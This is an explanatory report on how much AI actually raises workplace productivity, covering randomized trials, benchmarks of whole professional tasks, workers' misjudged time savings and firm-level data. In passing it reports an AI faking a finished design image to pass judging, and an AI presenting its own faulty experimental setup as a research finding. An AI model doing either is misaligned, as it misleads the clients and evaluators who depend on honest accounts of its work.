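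A few early failures could put someone off AI for a long time, even if it would have been useful. Suppose AI can do 70% of a worker's tasks well, and 100 such workers each try it on three tasks chosen at random. By chance alone, about 22 of them will see it fail at least twice. If those 22 give up, they will never find out that it could do most of their tasks. The workers who start with successes will keep going, and some will discover that AI is less reliable than it first seemed. Because only people who keep using AI can correct a wrong first impression, the group tends to use it less than it should.

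No trial described here tested that mechanism directly. The fall in Copilot use after the first weeks fits it, but Dillon and colleagues attribute the early peak to curiosity and training sessions. At Procter & Gamble, people who enjoyed the workshop more also raised their expectations of future AI use more. The good experience may have changed their expectations, or people who were becoming more positive about AI may have enjoyed the workshop more.

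### Results that newer models have probably overtaken

These experiments are old by the standards of AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues released the BCG results as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published them in March 2026. It published the Procter & Gamble results in June 2026, about two years after the workshops. The Copilot trial ended in October 2024. None of the workers could use anything like the agents that people now delegate hours of work to.

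GPT-4's mistake on the brand case is probably the most dated result. Current models are much better at comparing long documents with a spreadsheet, and an agent can open both files and check its own calculations. A consultant given the same case today would probably do better with a leading model than without one. Newer models would probably also increase the gains in speed and quality on the product exercise, and improve on what one person at Procter & Gamble managed with GPT-4.

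The measured effect of Copilot on email may be out of date in a different way. In 2024 it could summarise a thread or draft a reply, but the worker still had to go through the inbox. An agent with permission to sort, answer and file messages could save far more of those 11.7 hours, if people trusted it to write to their clients.

Better models probably haven't solved misplaced trust. People learn to check an AI that is wrong a third of the time, but most will stop checking one that is wrong one time in fifty, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The frontier has moved outward since 2023, but it is still uneven, both in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work and in tests where AI works entirely alone. Workers also have to relearn where the frontier is with each new model, and what they learned from the last one may mislead them.

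The finding that weaker workers gain most may not last either. It comes mainly from studies of chatbots and assistants that suggested answers to people doing the task themselves. When an agent does the task, the worker has to decide what to delegate, explain it and judge the result. That is similar to Anand and Idan's experiment and the trial with Kenyan business owners, where more capable people benefited more.

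Researchers have only recently begun to run workplace trials of agents. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial registered for February 2026, was meant to measure how different ways of designing and governing agents affect quality and productivity at a large company, but it was scheduled to last only ten days. In *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), employees of a large consulting firm can build and train their own AI coworkers. That trial runs from July 2026 to July 2027.

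## Tests of AI on whole pieces of real work

Workplace trials of agents have barely begun, but researchers have tested how well AI can complete a whole piece of work alone. They give a model a brief and the relevant files, and people judge the finished work, usually by comparing it with a professional's. The best models come close to the experts on some of these tests but fail most of the time on others, and the same model can do both.

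### Office tasks, freelance projects and one group's own work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared the AI's work with a human's, and the best models of 2025 were approaching the human experts in quality.

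Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, has since run newer models on the GDPval tasks that OpenAI published and on its own private, extended set. Five of the models scored between 79% and 86% on the public tasks but only 58% to 65% on the private ones. The private tasks may be harder, but Claude Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones, so some of the others have probably had more practice on work like the public set.

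Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed (Mazeika, Gatti et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects come from the hiring site Upwork and cover 23 fields, including animation, architecture and data analysis, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*AI打工大排行*, 2026). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or an average of about $600 each.

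Human judges compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the best agent's projects, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By July 2026, the best agent, Fable 5, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which would probably do better.

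Part of that rise comes from better equipment. In the 2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 could also use up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used all of it, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average professional's fee. Many attempts cost less than $150, but a client would still have to work out which one in six projects to accept.

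Epoch AI's staff tested models on 11 tasks from their own jobs, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Even the two leading models, which met 65% of the requirements in October, made serious mistakes. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included so much information that the graphic was hard to understand.

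In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index. Both models fell short of the employee standard on every task, though two Claude models matched the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

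### Why the verdicts differ

Better models can't explain all of the differences between these tests, because several of them tested Fable 5. The table also includes a test by Toloka, another company that supplies data to AI developers. In that test, agents look up a company's policy, use its software and have to leave its records in the correct state.

| Test | Work | What the score measures | Fable 5 |
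|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Professional tasks in many occupations | Quality of the finished work | 78.6% |
| Mercor's private extension | More tasks of the same kind | Quality of the finished work | 65.3% |
| Toloka | Following company policy in business software | Tasks done correctly five times out of five | 57.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Projects at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% |

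The type of work probably accounts for most of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate graphical programs for 3D modelling, video or sound, and agents are still poor at this. The length of the work matters less. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

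Scores also depend on the pass mark. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* consists of 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. An agent that met 90% of the requirements every time would score zero on this test and 90% on Epoch's. Both scores would be accurate, but the first would matter more to a tax adviser who has to sign the return.

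The results also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and used an image generator to fake the finished picture. Anyone who opens the 3D model can see that the picture is fake, but an AI judge that can't use the software well is unlikely to open it. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI judging can help compare models even if it can't show whether any of them is good enough.

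All of these tests measure what AI can do alone, but work that fails them might still be very useful to a person. A freelance animator could take a rejected advertisement from Fable 5, fix the two worst scenes and finish in half the time. Low scores on the Remote Labor Index are good evidence that AI can't yet replace most freelancers on whole projects, but weak evidence about how much it could help them.

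### Why AI is much better at some work than other work

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy proposed an explanation for this unevenness and for why people disagree so much about AI. He thinks many people judge it by a free version of ChatGPT they tried a year earlier, and laugh at mistakes that the best models no longer make. But even the best paid model might not impress them. The most dramatic recent progress has been in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research, while most people want help with searching, writing and advice. People who use the best agents for technical work all day have had a very different experience, so the two groups talk past each other.

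Karpathy's explanation depends on how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A computer can score code by running tests on it and can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so a model can train on millions of attempts without a person checking them. No program can reliably tell whether a letter to an angry customer is tactful. Developers have to use people's ratings or another model's opinion instead, which are slower to collect or easier to fool.

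In a November 2025 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy listed three conditions for this kind of practice: the model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. In April he added that the unevenness is also partly commercial, because technical abilities are worth more to business customers and developers therefore assign more staff to them.

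Epoch's results support him. The leading models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed broad judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also found that a model's advantage depends on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Opus 5.5 is also a very strong model, so his comparison doesn't show how much someone would gain by switching from a free model of 2025.

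Other results are harder to explain by automatic checking alone. Digital art is difficult for a computer to score, yet it was among the work that models did quickly on the Remote Labor Index. Mollick found no major errors when Fable 5.2 rebuilt a literature course, a task very different from a mathematics problem. Models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing and pictures, and some skills they acquire through practice on code, such as planning a long task, may carry over to other work.

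AI also still does badly at some tasks with a clear score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a new way of training models as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Karpathy's conditions could explain this, because each attempt is expensive and a model can't practise research a million times. If so, his theory depends more on how cheaply people can check a result than on whether they can check it.

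His commercial reason may matter more as developers turn to ordinary office work. A computer can easily check whether an agent has filled in a form correctly, so models can practise this kind of work. OpenAI reports that, on a test of operating everyday programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If that progress continues, some office workers will soon see the kind of change that programmers saw.

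Karpathy is probably right that old or free models mislead people. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 scored six times as high as the best one in October 2025, so anyone who judged AI by the earlier agent would have greatly underestimated the later one. But this can't be the only reason people find AI less useful than they expected. Epoch's researchers, who follow AI for a living, tested the newest models on their own work and still would not have accepted the results from an employee.

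A stronger test would give a current agent to people who have only used a free chatbot, let them work with it for a month, then ask them again how useful AI is. If he is right about technical work, the programmers among them should change their minds much more than the writers.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are difficult partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps to update a company's policies for a new regulation, and it gets each step right 95% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the result and errors on different steps are unrelated, the chance that the whole task succeeds is:

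0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a 20-step task only 36% of the time. To complete the ten-step task 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent notices and fixes some of its mistakes. If it fixed half of them, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the ten-step task 78% of the time. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent to criticise the first one's work partly to catch such mistakes. But the calculation is too optimistic if one error leads to others, as when GPT-6 Astra treated its own faulty set-up as a discovery.

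Toloka's result illustrates the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. Fable 5 did 57.8% of the tasks correctly on all five attempts. An agent would be expected to get that score if it had about a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, or if it always succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks and always failed the rest. A company would much prefer the second kind of agent, because the company could learn which tasks to hand over and stop checking the results.

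### The cost of checking

Even a good answer may not save any time if it takes too long to check. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour without AI. She spends 5 minutes asking for it and 15 minutes checking the result, and three times in ten the result is so poor that she has to do the whole task herself. Her average time is:

5 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes

She saves 22 minutes on average. If the same result took 40 minutes to check, her average would be 63 minutes, and she would be better off without AI. With the other numbers unchanged, AI saves her time only if checking takes less than 37 minutes.

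Her time would also vary widely around the average. When checking takes 15 minutes, she finishes in 20 minutes seven times out of ten and in 80 minutes the other three. She may well remember the 80-minute cases better, even though she saves time overall.

Some of these assumptions make AI look worse than it is, because people can often repair a poor result without starting again. The assumptions that the worker finds every serious error in 15 minutes and has something else to do while the AI works make it look better than it is.

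Programmers may gain so much from AI because code is easy to check. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the software company Shopify, had an agent try to speed up a widely used piece of the company's code. The agent ran about 120 experiments in around two days, and the finished version ran 53% faster on a standard speed measure. The code already had 974 automatic tests, so a computer could detect at once when a change had broken something. Such tests make it easier both to train models on code and to use them for programming.

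The compliance officer has nothing like this, so she still reads the whole regulation. A better model won't save her much time until she, and whoever relies on her signature, trusts it enough to read less. If she stopped checking its answers, her time would drop at once from 38 minutes to the 5 she spends asking, but any remaining errors would go out under her name.

She could ask another AI model to do the checking, but AI models don't yet judge AI work reliably. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted two to three times as many of the newest models' projects as human judges did, and in Epoch's November test, models ranked their own output above better work by humans.

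### What the models don't know about a workplace

A model may also do poor work because nobody has told it what a good result would be. People in an office know which client dislikes long emails, why the last version of a policy failed, and whose figures the finance director trusts. They rarely write this down, and the person assigning the work may not realise that the model needs to be told.

The tests leave out different amounts of this. In GDPval, most of the hard work of deciding what the task is and finding the relevant files is done before the model starts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, so some of their apparent lack of ability may be due to missing information. Epoch AI describes another benchmark, APEX-Agents, that is closer to work in a real office. In one of its tasks, an agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach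 counts as personal data under European law, and the files include documents about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe.

Epoch's own tests gave the models the background information a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no feedback. A new employee who hands in a cluttered chart gets comments and does better on the next one, so the tests may understate what the models could do with a patient manager. Still, the tests resemble the way most people use AI, which is to ask once and then decide whether the answer is good. More files would not necessarily have helped, since Fable 5.1 already had plenty of examples of Epoch's charts.

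Supplying the missing information takes time too. If the worker in the calculation needed 30 minutes to explain the task instead of 5, her average would rise from 38 minutes to 63, the same as when checking was slow. But if she could reuse the explanation for nine more tasks of the same kind, the ten would average about 40 minutes each.

AI is therefore likely to help more with work that repeats, and to help people who have written down how they want it done. Most people make one-off requests, which benefit little from written instructions. Agents can store such instructions as reusable skills, but hardly anyone at a typical company uses skills yet.

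## How workers' estimates of AI's help compare with measurement

Surveys of time saved rely on workers' guesses about how long their tasks would have taken without AI. Researchers can check these guesses by randomly choosing which tasks a worker may use AI for, then comparing the times. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two such trials with software developers. In the first, the developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down.

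### Developers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For almost all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

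Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%.

The developers were generally decent judges of time. They forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, and the 19% figure came from times they recorded themselves for each task. But none of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct way to notice that AI was slowing them down.

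Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he gave up and did it by hand. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew well, and they complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years.

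Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why the developers still thought they were faster with AI. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

The trial was small, and its confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 2% to 39% more time. The slowdown may therefore have been slight. But even if tasks took only 2% longer with AI, the developers were badly wrong to think it had saved them 20%. The evidence that they misjudged AI is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Neither finding provides much evidence about beginners, or about people starting a new program instead of maintaining one with a million lines of code.

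### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began another trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
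| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the later trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR (2026) calls the results very weak evidence and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

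TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found that AI cut task time by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. The estimated saving rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones would have gained about as much as the best in the sample. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, but the data contain no times for the tasks developers kept back, which may have gained far more.

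One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose someone submits nine tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI, on which AI saves 6%, and holds back one such 20-hour task. The trial would record a saving of 6%, but across all ten tasks AI would have cut the work from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 50%. That assumes the developer would have spent 20 hours on the tenth task if AI hadn't existed.

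### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

People can work much faster with AI without achieving much more, because they use it to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI doesn't affect the rest of the week. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156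 hours, so this person was 3.9 times as fast. If hardly anyone needed the website, the week was worth little more than one without AI.

METR (2026) uses a simple model to calculate how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making changes to a program, which take five hours each. AI cuts each change to one hour but doesn't help with the documents. If she still divides her time equally, she goes from 20 documents and 4 changes a week to 20 of each. The model measures the value of her work as the square root of documents multiplied by changes, so each extra change adds less value if the number of documents stays the same.

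| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could she do her old work with AI? | 40 ÷ (20 + 4) | 1.7 times |
| How much more valuable is her week? | √(20 × 20) ÷ √(20 × 4) | 2.2 times |
| How much longer would her new work take without AI? | (20 + 100) ÷ 40 | 3 times |

She could truthfully give any of these figures. A trial in which developers list their tasks in advance measures something close to the 1.7 figure. Bick and colleagues' survey question about hours saved corresponds to the 3, so even accurate answers to it can overstate the value of AI. The figures differ little when AI's help is modest. If AI only halved the time for each change, they would be 1.33, 1.41 and 1.5.

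*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical note behind this model, assumes that people choose their tasks to get the most value from limited time, which requires knowing how much AI helps with each one. The developers in the early-2025 trial didn't know, and someone who wrongly believes AI is saving time may spend more of the week on the wrong tasks.

The survey answers may also be too high. METR recruited participants through its own contacts, social media and emails that only about 2% of recipients answered, so many participants probably had strong views on AI. The median participant thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the trial that found a slowdown was running. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that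 both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

AI's estimates of how much it speeds up work can be worse than workers' own. Amy Deng of METR (2026) gave an AI judge 5,305 records of colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. By its estimates, AI had made the seven colleagues 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The colleagues Deng asked for their own estimates gave lower figures. She treats the judge's numbers as a rough upper limit, partly because one colleague would have skipped about half of the work Deng checked without AI. Epoch AI also treats its AI-judged estimates of engineers' time savings as an upper bound.

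### More recent results from METR

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem of developers who won't work without AI by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making it about 1.8 times as fast. This pilot suggests that newer models help considerably more on at least one kind of task, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

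METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined AI's effect on a whole company, using internal data, a survey of opinion and interviews with employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. This is closer to a measure of value because it measures improvement in models rather than hours saved. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

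The same difference between activity and value appears in Anthropic's code. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies more than twice as much research output per person if the code is as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

### People who aren't developers

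*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes among the general public on much smaller tasks. Its three experiments involved 2,691 people in the United States and used tasks that took less than five minutes, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. In one experiment, some people predicted how long such tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with a chatbot running on GPT-4o.

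People expected the chatbot to save them 56 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They accurately predicted how long tasks would take without AI, but tasks with AI took 86 seconds, about twice as long as they expected. Typing the request took 49 seconds on average, and they spent most of the remaining time reading the answer. A better model wouldn't have helped much with tasks this short. On easier tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, the chatbot made people slower.

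Trying the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was.

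One likely cause is that AI makes work feel easier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people. The chatbot didn't make them significantly faster overall, but they rated the tasks 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. People may mistake less effort for less time. If the developers did, that could explain why they believed they were faster and why they kept using Cursor.

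These studies are weak evidence about an office worker's day. Typing a request takes up much of a one-minute task but very little of a three-hour one, and the people who overestimated the saving were predicting it, while surveys ask workers to look back. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomized trial with longer professional tasks, AI cut the time taken by 20% among participants who finished. Product managers saved the most time, and did so on the simpler tasks. Professional designers saved time only on the hardest task, and their overall saving was too small to distinguish from chance. As with the open-source developers, AI helped least when people were doing work they already knew well.

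For ordinary office work, the best check on workers' estimates is Microsoft's Copilot trial, which found an average time saving close to what workers report in surveys. If that match isn't a coincidence, office workers may judge their gains better than the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did. When METR reviewed the research for its survey, that trial was the only study it knew of that had both asked people about their gains and measured them on the same work.

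### Which way the errors run

Most of the errors that have been measured in workers' estimates make AI look more useful than it is. Workers underestimate the time they spend prompting AI and checking its output, and they count its help with work they would not otherwise have done. They may also not notice the extra work it creates for colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI agents helped developers write more code, but the code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. A developer who felt twice as productive could have been right about her own part of the job but missed the added work for reviewers.

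There is much less evidence that workers underestimate AI's help. This could happen if people remember tedious checking and repairs better than many small savings. A person who delegates a task and turns to something else may also not notice how much the agent got done. METR's own staff may be underestimating their gains, since they know how wrong the earlier developers were. But METR leans towards thinking the staff's lower figures are more accurate.

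Gallup's finding that 65% of employees in organisations that have adopted AI see a positive effect on their productivity is therefore good evidence that they like the tools but weaker evidence that they get more done. If ordinary workers overestimate their gains as the developers did, AI currently helps them even less than surveys suggest and falls further short of what people expect. But AI can be useful without making people faster. A worker who finishes at the same time but less tired has still benefited, and many developers now turn down paid work that they would have to do without AI.

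These errors could also exaggerate the difference between heavy and light users. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, using AI raised people's opinion of its speed, so habit may account for some of the gains that frequent users report. People who gave up after a few bad answers may have the opposite bias. A survey could test for both biases by randomly choosing when respondents may use AI over a week or two, then comparing their estimates with the recorded times.

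## What company, pay and productivity data show

If AI saves millions of people an hour a week, some of that time should show up in broader measures, such as a company's sales per employee, its payroll or national output. Official records of pay and output don't depend on anyone guessing how long a letter would have taken without a chatbot. So far, most of these broader measures show much smaller gains than workers report.

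### What executives see

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of their firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

Executives reported how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. They chose from five answers, ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%, and 89% chose "no impact." Yotzov and colleagues counted each large effect as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over the three years. More than 90% of executives also reported no effect on how many people their firm employed.

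American workers, by comparison, told Bick and colleagues that AI was saving about 2.2% of all work hours by the spring of 2026. The two surveys were a few months apart, but that can't explain a difference this large. The 89% who reported no effect include executives at firms that don't use AI, but that can't explain it either. Even if every executive who reported an effect ran a firm that used AI, only about one in six firms using AI would have seen any effect.

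Executives who report no effect from AI may be missing real gains. Sales per employee can easily move by several per cent when a big customer leaves, so a 1% gain from AI would be almost impossible to spot. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 other corporate executives, who generally thought AI had raised productivity. But the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than the ones executives perceived, according to their later article, *AI, Productivity, and Work*. METR found the same pattern among individual software developers.

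Executives expect much more from AI over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers, who expected smaller productivity gains and more jobs than the executives did.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Number of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
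| Employees, United States | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Even so, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity, so the average forecast depends on the minority who expected a gain. The executives have forecast their own sales and staffing well a year ahead, which is some reason to take their answers seriously, but the effect of a fast-changing technology over three years is harder to forecast.

### How many businesses use AI

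In the same months that 78% of American executives said their firms used AI, only 18% of firms told the US Census Bureau that they did, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. The Bureau's 18% gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. When Yotzov and colleagues weighted US firms by their number of employees, the figure rose to 32%. The Bureau also asks only about the past two weeks, while the executives ticked any technology they currently used from a list that included robotics and image processing. Executives who volunteer for a central bank's monthly survey may also run more modern firms than most.

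AI use is growing quickly on the Census Bureau's measure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share of US businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share had reached about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees. But among those using AI last winter, 57% did so in only three or fewer parts of the business.

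Older figures aren't comparable. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). When it began asking about any business function, the share reporting AI use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, because an executive order changed the government's terminology, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with an explanation that this used to be called AI. The new term may make some owners who use a chatbot for invoices hesitate to report it.

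The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a payment card and expense software company whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

### Danish workers' pay

If AI makes workers more productive, employers might pay them more. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this unusually well in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because Statistics Denmark let them link survey answers to official monthly records of workers' pay, hours and occupations. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, law, teaching and software development.

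Chatbot users earned more than non-users even before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's pay changed after its launch. By December 2024, two years later, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' pay or hours, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large time savings. Among users, 98% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

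Ivanova's 3% average time saving, mentioned above, comes from an earlier version of this study. If employers had passed all of it on as higher pay, the researchers would have detected the increase. If they had passed on a third, pay would have risen by about 1%, which the researchers couldn't have distinguished from zero. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit for workers, but not a large one.

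The March 2026 version adds that jobs were changing even though average pay wasn't. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, and those who did had pay growth 12 percentage points higher than other workers. They were too few to raise average pay, and people who were about to move up may simply have been more likely to try chatbots.

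These records end before most people could use an AI agent. They are good evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about agents that can take on a whole task, such as a lawyer's contract review.

### How a saving gets lost inside a company

A worker can save time without the employer gaining anything. Workers often spend the saved time on other tasks, as 85% of Danish chatbot users said they did. If a compliance officer at an insurance company saves half an hour on a letter and uses it to tidy old files, her afternoon is better but the company's income is unchanged. She might instead use the time for something valuable, such as finding a mistake in a policy, but that might not affect the accounts for years, if ever.

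Work that is finished faster may also have to wait for the next stage. Suppose a software team has 40 hours a week, and each change to its program takes an hour to write and an hour for a colleague to review, so the team releases 20 changes a week. AI then lets people write 30% more code in an hour.

| Situation | Changes released a week |
|---|---|
| No AI | 20 |
| AI, with the same hours for reviewing | 20, with 6 more waiting for review |
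| AI, with programmers moving some of their time to reviewing | 22.6 |
| The same, but each review takes 10% longer | 21.4 |

Even when the team divides its time perfectly, writing code 30% faster raises output by only 13%. If each review takes 10% longer, nearly half of that gain disappears. Someone also has to decide which changes are worth making, and AI may not speed up that decision at all.

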